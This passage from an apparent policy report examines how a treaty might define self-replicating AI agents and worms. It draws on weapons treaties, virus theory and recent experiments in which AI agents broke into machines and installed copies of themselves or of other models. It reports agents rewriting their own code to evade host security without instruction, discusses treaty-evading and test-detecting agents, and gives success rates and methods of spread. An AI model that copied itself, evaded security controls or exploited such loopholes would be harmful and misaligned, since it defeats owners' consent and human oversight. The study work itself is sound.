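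Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the older wording, but it might be under the new one. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, and adds that the word "capable" could extend the characterization to sensors and computers that merely might contribute to an attack.

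A worm that queries a hosted model raises the same question. If the worm cannot choose a target without the model, the two are functionally integrated and the model is part of the worm. A website that the worm uses only to look up a software manual is not part of it, but "operating together" could include both the model and the website. The September wording also has no equivalent of "in the execution of these tasks", which had tied the human's absence to particular functions. Without that phrase, a government could more easily argue that a person who approved a list of targets in advance had intervened.

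To reach this agreement, states gave up other parts of the text. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's complaint at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the characterization in the July draft "workable and principled" and asked states not to reduce its scope.

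The convention's review conference considered the report in November. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument and left open whether the result would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives a detailed account of the conference, though Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. At about two in the morning on the last night, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text read "elaborate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

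After more than a decade, the CCW's members have agreed on a description of the weapon but not on any new binding rule about it. The definition was probably not the main obstacle by the end. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, an objection that applies to any rule, however well drafted. The description may also have been easier to accept because the experts were asked only for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". States might contest the same description much more strongly if it determined which of their weapons they had to give up.

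### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a class of weapons without describing each one. It treats all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

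Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a water company may hold tonnes of chlorine, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may examine. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on these lists. Chlorine is on none of them, but its use as a weapon in Syria was still a violation.

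States can change the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals, without renegotiating the treaty. The convention's 41-member Executive Council considers a proposed change, and if it recommends adoption, the change goes through unless a member state objects within 90 days. After an objection, the conference of all member states decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. States first used this power after attackers poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Using Novichok agents as weapons was already illegal, but the schedules did not list them. The conference added such agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

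A definition helps an accuser when it covers a whole category and lists permitted purposes as exceptions. Under the cybercrime conventions, a prosecutor has to show that someone designed a program mainly for crime. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, so the state that holds it is expected to explain why. A worm treaty could likewise cover all self-propagating agents except those intended for listed purposes, such as research on closed networks.

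Aquantity test would not work for worms. A tonne of nerve agent is far more than a laboratory needs for testing gas masks, but one copy of a worm is enough for either research or an attack. A drafter would need some other outward sign of purpose, such as a built-in limit on where the program runs, a date on which it stops, or a register of the hosts whose owners agreed to the test.

### Devices a drafter can borrow

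A definition by purpose covers designs that nobody has thought of yet, as well as agents divided among many machines. Its main weakness is that purpose leaves little evidence. A government could describe almost any worm as a tool for testing its defences, and an investigator with a copy from an infected machine might have no way to disprove that claim.

Defining the agent by a technical feature, as the Wassenaar Arrangement does with evasion, gives investigators something to look for in the program itself. But defenders and attackers often use the same techniques, so an export control aimed at spyware firms also covered security researchers. Developers can also try to avoid the definition by building an agent without the specified feature.

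Lists offer the most certainty but go out of date the fastest. A list of known worms would do little against one that rewrites itself on each host. Targets change more slowly, so a treaty might instead list protected systems such as hospitals and power grids. But a worm can spread from an unlisted office to a listed hospital, and its operator may not have intended that.

Exemptions protect legitimate work, but a state that wants to keep a capability will also look for one that covers it. The law-enforcement exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention led to years of dispute over incapacitating drugs like the one Russian forces pumped into a Moscow theatre during the 2002 hostage crisis. In 2021 the member states decided, over Russia's opposition, that spraying such drugs was not a permitted form of law enforcement. In a treaty on self-propagation, an exemption tied to an observable condition,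 such as the consent of the receiving machine's owner, would be harder to interpret broadly than one for "security purposes".

A standing body that updates an annex could keep technical terms current, such as how much of a harness counts as a replica. States may not want to give it that power, because changing a technical term can outlaw a weapon they already have. Updates may stall if every member keeps a veto, but the strongest cyber powers may refuse to join if a majority can decide. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 20 months after the Salisbury attack to agree to add Novichok agents to its annex, even though the chemical was known and a procedure was already in place.

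The CCW experts' working characterization allows talks to continue without a settled definition. The December draft expressly allowed later changes to the wording and the exclusion of certain types of system. This works for a negotiation, but a state cannot breach the characterization because everyone has agreed that it is not binding.

### Agents that look for loopholes

These devices all date from a time when people looked for the gaps in treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that AI agents might exploit legal loopholes too, "whether by state order or not". It warns especially about "loyal-but-lawless" agents, which serve their government's interests without regard to its legal commitments. Such an agent might violate a treaty without being told to, because it judged that this would help its government.

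Other governments would struggle to tell an ordered violation from an unordered one, and might assume the worst. The article argues that this deniability would hurt even an honest state, because it could not easily prove that its agents would keep its promises. The article also gives reasons to expect more violations from AI agents than from officials. Agents have less to fear from sanctions or a ruined career, are less likely to leak to the press, and may be better at hiding what they did. It cites experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated tasks to machines, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat more often than human agents did. Those experiments tested dishonesty in general, so they support the worry about treaties only indirectly.

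A worm ban is vulnerable to redesign during an operation. A developer has to plan in advance to avoid a ban on exact copies, but an agent with access to the treaty's wording could change each successor just enough to fall outside it, or send its choices through a server so that the spread looked centrally directed. It could do this without an operator's request, so a definition that required intentional evasion would not cover it.

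The article proposes building agents that refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. This could reduce accidental breaches by states that want to comply, while requiring less intrusive inspection. But a state planning a secret attack would have a strong incentive to leave the restraint out. Even a compliant agent would need treaty wording it could apply before each move to another host, when it may lack information about who owns that host or whether the owner has agreed.

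## What computer science says about recognising self-replication

An inspector who knew who owned every host, and what each owner had agreed to, would still have to decide whether a program replicates itself. Computer scientists formalised this question in the 1980s and proved that no procedure can answer it for every program. The proof matters for a treaty, but it rules out less than it may seem to.

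### Cohen's definition of a virus

In November 1983 Fred Cohen wrote an experimental program for a security seminar, and Leonard Adleman suggested the name "virus" for it. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a "possibly evolved copy" of itself.

The word "evolved" allows the copy to differ from the original. One of Cohen's sample programs inserts random, useless statements into each new copy, so two copies may look different. The definition also doesn't require harm or a lack of consent. Cohen described a "compression virus" that asks the user's permission, shrinks program files to save disk space and attaches itself to each one. It still counts as a virus, as does a compiler (software that turns code into a program a machine can run) when it compiles a new version of itself.

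However, the definition requires a program to infect another program. Cohen wrote that the Xerox worm did not qualify, because it moved through a network without infecting anything. A treaty that used this wording could cover a compiler but not a worm.

Human involvement makes no difference either. Cohen carried out every infection in the 1983 experiments by hand as a precaution. If self-propagation were defined as spreading without human decisions, those infections would not have counted.

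Cohen later wrote a formal version, which *Turing machines and computer viruses* (van Zelst, 2008) sets out line by line. It applies to a machine M paired with a set V of symbol sequences, which one can think of as programs. The pair meets the definition if, whenever M starts to run any member of V, it later writes the same member or another one in a separate part of its memory. This version doesn't mention a host program, so it covers free-standing copies, including worms.

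The formal version covers programs that rewrite themselves, because it requires only that each member of the set produce another member. But this requirement excludes a program that counts its copies and stops after the thousandth generation, a gap that a drafter should avoid. Belonging to the same set also does not show that programs are related, since two unrelated worms put into one set still meet the condition.

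### The part of the copying that the environment does

Whether a program copies itself depends on the machine that runs it. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis quotes Cohen's results that any finite sequence of symbols is a virus on some machine, and that there are machines on which every sequence is a virus and others on which none is. A photocopier is a rough physical equivalent of a machine on which every sequence is a virus, since it copies any page placed on it, but nobody would call the page self-replicating.

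*An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (Adleman, 1988) makes the environment part of the definition of a virus. Its model computer holds a fixed number of programs and data files, and a virus is a function that turns each program into an infected form. When an infected program runs, it may do damage, just do its usual job, or do its usual job and also infect other programs. The fixed number of programs excludes anything that copies itself into a new file, as *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective* (Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion, 2006) points out, and worms commonly arrive that way.

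Later researchers built their definitions on the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved decades before anyone wrote a virus. Gladychev (2019) explains in *Computer Viruses* that a program can print its own text by storing that text with a gap in it, together with instructions for filling the gap. This avoids the need to store a complete copy, which would have to contain another complete copy, and so on without end.

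Kleene's theorem is more general. For any computable procedure f that takes a program and an input, there is a program e whose result on every input x is f(e, x), so e can use its own text. If f is the instruction "replace every program file with this program", e is a virus. In practice a program can usually read its own file, but the theorem shows that it does not need to. Removing one feature from a general-purpose computer would therefore not make self-copying impossible.

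Bonfante and colleagues define a virus in relation to a "propagation function", the procedure that combines the virus with its target. Some viruses copy only their own code, while others also copy the propagation function. A copy without the propagation function may lie dormant on its new host if nothing there starts it. Similarly, if an AI agent copies its harness to host B but leaves its weights on host A, the harness on B can act only while something else supplies the model.

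A drafter has to decide how much help an agent can get from its environment and still count as self-replicating. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, an agent could "replicate" by having a cluster start another instance of a service, and the cluster's own software could carry out much of the process. Every worm relies on its hosts, if only to store and run its files. One option is to ask whether the new copy would have appeared if the agent had done nothing. That would exclude a file that a technician copies by hand, but not a worm that uses a host's ordinary copy command.

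### The limits of testing before release

Cohen's proof that no procedure can recognise every virus works by contradiction. Suppose inspectors have a procedure, D, that can read any program and correctly report whether it is a virus. A programmer can then write a program, C, that runs D on C's own text. If D reports that C is a virus, C does nothing. If D reports that C is harmless, C infects another program. Either report is wrong, so D cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

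The same limit applies to other treaty wordings. Evans connects it to Rice's theorem in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Under that theorem, no procedure can answer, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what a program will do. "Does it choose its own targets?" and "Does it always wait for a server's command?" are such questions. Undecidability therefore gives drafters no reason to prefer a definition based on copying to one based on human decisions. A definition could avoid this limit by referring only to a program's text, such as a particular string of characters, but a developer could then evade the definition by changing the text.

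The result means that a treaty cannot rely on a perfect general test for self-replication before release. Any test that always finishes will wrongly clear some programs or wrongly flag others. Evans stresses that such a test may still be right about nearly all programs. The people who run it can also choose which error they prefer, although a test that avoided missing any worms by flagging every program would be useless.

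An AI agent that could tell when it was being tested, and behaved differently, would cause a problem similar to C's. It would not have to contain the inspectors' own procedure, which is the requirement that may make C look too contrived to matter.

The mathematics also describes an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in theory someone could check them all, but Evans notes that even a very small computer has far too many. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns argue in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection* that a computer operating in the real world is not simply a finite version of the idealised machine. That caution seems especially relevant to an agent whose next step depends on replies from a hosted model.

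The proof does not rule out judging one particular program. Cohen noted that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it. His example virus began with the line "1234567", so a scanner could look for that line, but would miss the virus if someone changed the line to "123456". A developer can also design a system so that its limits are easy to prove. It is therefore possible in principle to meet the Beijing scientists' request for proof that a system will not replicate, although such a proof would be very hard to produce for a large AI model for other reasons.

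A finished run is easier still to check, because the inspector only has to establish what the program did, not predict what it might ever do. With complete records, that means finding the original and the copy, then checking what wrote the copy and when. A record of the program copying itself also proves that it was able to, but a record without a copy doesn't prove that it was unable to, because it might behave differently on the next run. This favours banning acts of propagation rather than the ability to propagate, at least where outsiders have to do the checking.

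Complete records are hard to keep, however. Cohen examined several computer systems in the 1980s and found that none even tracked who owned a program that other people ran. Matching a sample to a known virus can also be hard. Spinellis proved that reliably identifying versions of a known, mutating virus of limited length is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Antivirus firms get around this by accepting a few false alarms, but a government that accuses another of breaking a treaty can tolerate fewer errors.

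### Ten hosts and three shapes

Investigators can draw a finished operation as a propagation tree, with an arrow from each host to any hosts whose compromise it caused. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (Wang, Chen and Chen, 2010) uses such trees to study worms and counts the first host as generation 0.

Arrows alone leave out most of the information a treaty would need. Each hop should also carry three labels: what moved, who or what chose the target, and whether the target's owner consented. It also helps to define what an arrow means. If it follows the connection through which the compromise arrived, investigators can draw it from network records and use the labels to record control.

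Suppose that an operation starts on an operator's server, at generation 0, and reaches ten other hosts.

- In a star, the server reaches all ten directly, so they all belong to generation 1.
- In a chain, the server reaches host 1, host 1 reaches host 2, and so on to host 10, which belongs to generation 10.
- In a branching tree, the server reaches hosts 1 and 2. Host 1 reaches hosts 3, 4 and 5, and host 2 reaches host 6. Host 3 reaches hosts 7 and 8, host 6 reaches host 9, and host 7 reaches host 10. Generations 1 to 4 then contain two, four, three and one hosts.

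A rule might require at least two generations, meaning that at least one host the operation reached went on to reach another. The table applies this rule to five operations with these shapes.

| Operation | Generations after the server | What moved | Who or what chose the targets | Owners consented? | Meets the two-generation rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: break-ins run from the server | 1 | Remote-control program | The server | No | No |
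| Chain: a worm | 10 | Complete agent | The copy on the previous host, after the first hop | No | Yes |
| Chain: an intruder working through one host to reach the next | 10 | Remote-control program | The intruder at the server | No | Yes |
| Branching tree: a worm | 4 | Complete agent | The copies on the hosts, after the first two hops | No | Yes |
| Branching tree: office computers passing on an update | 4 | The update | The company's technicians | Yes | Yes |

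The rule covers both worms and excludes the star, as a drafter would probably want. It also covers the intruder's chain and the office update, which have the same shapes as the worms. The label for consent distinguishes the update from a worm, and the label for the choice of target does the same for the intruder's chain. If investigators can't fill in those labels, a two-generation rule will treat ordinary lateral movement as self-propagation.

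The rule would also miss some worms. If defenders disconnected the network just after the server had placed a worm on all ten hosts, the tree would be a star, even if every copy was ready to spread. A developer could produce the same shape deliberately by having each copy report possible targets to the server, which would then break into them automatically.

A worm that spreads freely is unlikely to form a star by chance. In Wang and colleagues' main model, every infected host is equally likely to cause the next infection. The chance that the first ten new infections all come from the original machine is then 1 in 10 × 9 × … × 1, or about 1 in 3.6 million. A star of that size is therefore good evidence that something kept the copies from spreading, but it doesn't show whether the cause was central direction or a design meant to imitate it.

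The model also gives a reason for a treaty to judge the whole operation instead of each host. On average, half of the infected hosts never infect another, as with hosts 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10 in the branching tree. An inspector who examined only those hosts would find no onward spread. An accuser would not need to trace the whole tree, because proof that the agent on host 1 compromised host 3 would establish a second generation.

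Wang and colleagues assume that each worm starts on one host and never infects the same host twice. Real outbreaks don't always fit these assumptions, and investigators have been able to reconstruct some past outbreaks more fully than others. If two copies of a worm reach the same host by different routes, that host could belong to two generations, so a treaty would need a rule such as counting only the earliest successful compromise.

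Cohen proposed counting hops for a different purpose. Under his "flow distance" policy, a system would add one to a file's distance each time one user shared it with another, and make the file unusable once its distance exceeded a set limit. Like a generation count, flow distance measures how far something has travelled, not whether it is harmful, so a low limit would also block useful files.

### How alike a replica has to be

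Labelling "what moved" requires deciding when the agent on the next host counts as a replica. An AI agent's parts can change separately, so one can distinguish four degrees of sameness, from strictest to loosest.

One test of whether a program has copied itself from host A to host B is whether every file on host B matches the one on host A. Investigators can check this quickly by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But even a worm that doesn't try to hide might fail the test, because each copy may need its own settings and will probably keep its own log.

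**The same weights in a new harness.** An agent might write a new harness because host B runs a different operating system. Matching weights would be strong evidence that both hosts held the same model, but would not show that one copy came from the other, since thousands of unrelated people may have downloaded the same open-weight model.

Compressing or retraining a model can change a large share of the numbers in its weights and still leave an agent that works in much the same way. Compression can store the numbers less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine, while retraining adjusts them using new examples. Comparing the original and altered files may still reveal that one came from the other, but there is no obvious point at which a retrained model becomes a different one.

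**A different model with the same goal.** The agent on A could install another developer's model on B and pass on its goal and notes. That text would be the only part of the original agent on B. The owner of B might see no practical difference from a copy of the original agent, yet an office assistant does something very similar when it gives a task to a sub-agent that uses another model.

A definition that required exact copying would be easy to check but almost as easy to avoid. Bonfante and colleagues show how to construct a virus that produces a new version of itself each time it runs, with no limit on the number of versions. Adding material that doesn't change the program's behaviour is enough to make a new version. An AI agent could go further and rewrite its harness for every host. The definition would also fit ordinary software distribution better than worms, because a company usually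 wants the same update on every machine.

Requiring the two agents to behave alike would not solve the problem, because Cohen proved that whether two programs behave alike is also undecidable. Two versions of a program could each run a procedure that tests whether they are equivalent. If the result is "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0. If the result is "different", neither prints anything and they behave identically, so the procedure is wrong in both cases. Investigators can still compare two particular agents, but a treaty can't assume that a general test will settle every dispute.

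Cohen's formal version suggests a more promising approach based on descent instead of resemblance. A treaty could count the agent on B as a successor if the agent on A caused it to run and it then caused another agent to run on C. All four degrees of sameness could meet that test, so rewriting files or changing models would not avoid it. Similar files would be evidence of descent, but the definition would not require them.

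A test of descent is broad enough to cover a compiler that builds its own next version and an office assistant whose sub-agents start further sub-agents on other machines. It would need to be combined with a test of whether each host's owner consented, because an authorised series of sub-agents and a worm can have the same line of descent.

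## Experiments in which AI agents copied themselves to other machines

Investigators rarely have a complete record of how a program reached a machine, but researchers who build their own network can record nearly everything on it. Since 2024, several groups have used such networks to test whether AI agents can copy themselves, though they counted different things as a copy. In nearly all the tests, the researchers built the agent to spread or told it to, so the results are evidence of ability, not inclination.

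### Copies on a single computer

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, had replicated themselves. Each model ran in a harness that let it give commands to a computer, and the researchers told it to make a copy of itself. A trial succeeded if a second, separate instance was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The researchers also described copies that made further copies.

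In 2025 the group tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate in this sense. Some had as few as 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights), which is small enough to run on a personal computer.

Critics replied on technical forums that the task amounted to copying a working installation into another folder on the same computer, with some adjustments. The agent didn't have to break in anywhere, find a machine able to run it or avoid notice, and anyone who found the copy could easily shut it down. The Fudan researchers saw their results as an early warning. They feared that people would eventually lose control of AI systems that took over more and more devices.

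Both sides have a point because they are using different definitions. The Beijing scientists' red line doesn't mention a second machine, so the Fudan agents arguably crossed it. A definition that requires spread from one host to another would exclude them, because a chain of copies on one computer has no hops between hosts. The critics' definition is better for a worm treaty, since the owner could stop all the copies by switching off one computer. Each agent copied its own weights and harness, the researchers chose the destination, and the model stayed on the machine where it started.

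The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) instead splits replication into parts. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, covering how an agent might obtain money and computing power, get hold of a model's weights, install them elsewhere and keep them running. They tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the parts. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of solving a task within ten attempts.

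The institute never asked a model to complete every step in one run, so there was no copy to trace. A benchmark like this could support a rule about what a system can do, like the one in the Beijing statement, but it doesn't help classify an outbreak. It is also out of date as a measure of ability, because later agents have completed the whole sequence.

### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues combined breaking into a machine and copying an agent to it in a single experiment. Most of their runs used two containers, which are sealed-off environments that behave like separate computers, on one server. One container held the agent, and the other held a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The agent had to break into the second container, then install and start a model and a harness there. The run succeeded if the new installation answered requests. Their definition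 of chain replication is also one of the more useful for a treaty drafter.

| Acting model | Weights it had to install | Successes in runs without a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
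| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in about 7% of all its runs. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, which lowers its overall success rate to about 15%.

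The middle column matters more for a treaty than the success rates. Claude and GPT are hosted models whose weights the agents could not copy, so the researchers stored the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in the agent's container along with a harness and configuration files. Claude or GPT broke into the target and installed that package. The model that did this kept running on its provider's computers and apparently copied none of its own parts to the target, since even the harness it worked in was custom.

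The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is thus the rate at which it installed another company's model, Qwen. This is not self-replication under any definition based on resemblance. It could count under a definition based on descent, but only if the Qwen installation had then compromised another host, and the runs with Claude and GPT ended before that point.

The open-weight models installed themselves with help from a sub-agent. After breaking in, the first agent started a second, passed on the login details it had found, and left the second agent to set up the copy. The researchers divided the work this way because a single agent tended to run out of room for new information. A treaty that exempted "starting a sub-agent" without further conditions could therefore exempt a clear case of self-copying.

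In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model, directly from the first machine. In others, it worked out for itself that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and downloaded them from there. The target ends up with the same weights either way, but an investigator would find no large transfer between the two machines in the second case. Treaty wording that requires an agent to "transfer its weights" would not cover these runs.

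Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In most of these runs, they saved the state of the compromised container, used it as the starting point for the next hop and launched the next agent themselves, either by hand or with their own software. The second hop succeeded in 10 of 114 runs and the third in 6 of the 94 in which the model did not refuse. In a variant where the sub-agent launched the next attacker, 2 of 32 runs succeeded with the largest Qwen model and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B.

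For the longest demonstration, the researchers rented four virtual machines (simulated computers that run on larger physical ones) in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. The agent and its copies spread to the other three machines one after another in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time and passing on the original prompt. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the third-generation copy was still working.

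The agents chose how to break in, but the researchers had chosen every target and set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next one in line. Under GovAI's wording, this would still count as a worm, because nobody compromised the machines separately. A definition based on who selected each target might exclude it, and a government could exploit that by giving its worm a fixed list of addresses. The clause on target parameters in the CCW's December text might not close that loophole, since a list of named machines is arguably more than a parameter.

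### Infected machines without a model

Guan and colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembled an ordinary worm outbreak. They built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, and planted at least one security flaw in each. They released one agent, left it alone for seven days and repeated the experiment 15 times.

On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 of the 33 hosts and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the total. The average run reached about five generations, and two runs reached seven. Only 44% of individual break-in attempts succeeded, but the worm still spread because other copies tried again where one had failed.

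Here the copies picked their own targets. Before attacking a host, a copy reserved it through a shared coordination service so that no two copies worked on the same one. The copies also pooled the passwords they found. The service kept track of decisions the copies had made, so it would be weak evidence that the worm was centrally directed. A government might still argue otherwise, so a treaty should make clear that sharing information is not the same as central direction.

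Only five of the 33 hosts represented machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that large models usually need. The worm is designed so that a copy that takes over a GPU machine installs the model there, and copies on weaker devices send their queries to that model. Even if the worm took over all five, about three-quarters of the infected hosts in an average run would have a harness but no model.

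In the main experiments, a shared pool of GPUs processed the model queries from every copy of the worm, because the team had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once. The worm still started extra copies when it captured a GPU machine, but it did not have to install a model there. The 61.8% figure therefore measures the spread of the harness. In a separate test with GPUs physically attached to the hosts, the worm installed a working model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

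None of the copies in the main runs would pass the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "complete, functional replica" test, although a network owner would have had about 20 infected machines to clean. All the copies would meet GovAI's definition. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure because requests move to another GPU machine when one goes down, but this holds only while the copies can reach at least one such machine. Such a worm is harder to stop than one that depends on a single server and easier to stop than one with a model on every host.

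The researchers had also written tools that packaged the worm's code and launched it on a new host, because small models kept making errors at this stage. With these tools, copying succeeded on 88% of the hosts that the worm had broken into, and the model mainly dealt with installation problems. The tools travelled with the worm as part of its harness, so it seems fair to attribute their work to the agent, although one could argue that the tools did the copying. The case for attribution is weaker when a cluster's own software starts another instance.

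The agents sometimes rewrote their own code to get around a host's security controls, without being instructed to. A ban on identical copies would have stopped applying to those agents partway through the outbreak, even though the developer had not planned to evade it. Because a copy could alter the software that produced its logs, the team also probed each host directly for running agents and traces of a launch, and counted a host only if the logs and the probe agreed. After a real outbreak, nobody would have this second source unless the network's owner had set it up beforehand.

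### Television boxes and borrowed models

Both experiments assumed that the network included chips normally found in data centres. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether an agent could replicate using cheap household devices instead. They point out that such a worm could copy its weights to each new device or download them again from a public online repository.

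*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes one test that ran a single model with 26 billion parameters across 15 unbranded Android television boxes, bought for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and handled two of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) before passing the result on. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so a hundred-word reply would take more than five minutes.

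The researchers installed the model by hand, so nothing copied itself, but the test is relevant to how many hosts an agent occupies. Each box held only a small share of the weights, much as in the divided agent that Dubber and Lazar described. Dubber and Lazar's design included spare fragments. This test had fifteen boxes with two layers on each and apparently no spares, so unplugging one box would presumably have stopped that copy of the model.

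量子位 also relays an estimate of scale based on the Kimwolf botnet, which consisted largely of such boxes and cheap routers and controlled more than two million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, but with only roughly the computing power of 40 high-end data-centre GPUs. This limited computing power fits Zhou and Freeman's view that such a replicator would be slow, doubling in number over days.

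In a second test, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had to spread an AI model through an isolated network of eight emulated Android devices. The agent had to find the devices, transfer the files, get a model running on each and start the next generation. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The model it installed was much smaller than GLM-5.2, with 8 billion parameters.

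GLM-5.2 is far too large for such a device, so it presumably ran elsewhere throughout. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer still make mistakes when they carry out all the steps in sequence, which suggests that the small model on each device could not have continued the spread alone. If so, GLM-5.2 directed the worm without moving, and a definition based on complete replicas could be met by the complete small model on each infected device, even though that model did not direct the worm. The number of generations also can't be inferred from the number of devices, since eight devices could all have been infected from one source, one after another in a chain, or in some combination of the two.

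The agent did not have to defeat any security to enter the devices. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the researchers had left a maintenance connection open on each device without a password, and it describes the results as an upper bound for this reason. Many cheap devices do have weak protection, so the case is plausible, but a treaty that referred to "breaking in" or "defeating protective measures" would not cover it. A test based on the owner's consent would, because leaving a device unlocked does not amount to consenting to entry.

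The pair also tested how well a model could cope with unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters, again installing a different model rather than itself, got it running on eight of nine types of device, according to 量子位. When one generation passed its troubleshooting notes to the next, the success rate for such installations rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Notes like these would make each copy different from its parent and better at spreading. Investigators who found them could also use them as evidence that one copy descended from another.

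### Doubts about realism

All these experiments made the agent's task easier than it would be on a real network, as the researchers acknowledge. Air and colleagues gave the agent the name of its target, used applications with one simple flaw and left out the defences a company would normally have. Their targets also stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. Guan and colleagues installed no software to detect or resist an attack, and every host was vulnerable. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) described Anthropic's tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

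Air and colleagues discuss another obstacle, the size of the models. A transfer of 119 gigabytes could expose the agent, and few servers on the open internet have GPUs able to run the model. The researchers think the main bottleneck on real networks is probably finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable. But they note that companies with AI hardware routinely move files of this size, and that the models are shrinking. In their tests, the 27-billion-parameter model did better than the 122-billion-parameter one and needed one GPU instead of two.

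They also point out that the success rate on the same task rose from 6% to 81% between the Claude models released in May 2025 and February 2026. That rise comes from one easy target, so it doesn't show how fast agents are improving against defended networks. Guan and colleagues' defence is that they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding or resisting removal because they wanted to isolate the agent's reasoning. Their results could therefore understate what a determined attacker would build, though the density of vulnerable hosts tends to make them overstate it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

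Saxton let a model with 1 billion parameters control three devices from a cheap home computer. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not one of the three and did not exist. This was one informal trial of a model far smaller than those Anthropic tested, but it illustrates why small models have had trouble with long sequences of steps. Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

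Some commentators question how novel the experiments are more than how realistic they are. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the Palisade agent "more a worm with a planner attached". Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat Anthropic described less novel than it seems. This criticism is almost an argument for a treaty, because a worm with a planner is a fair description of what Fei wants governments to restrict. It also suggests that drafters could start from the established meaning of "worm" instead of inventing a definition of AI replication.

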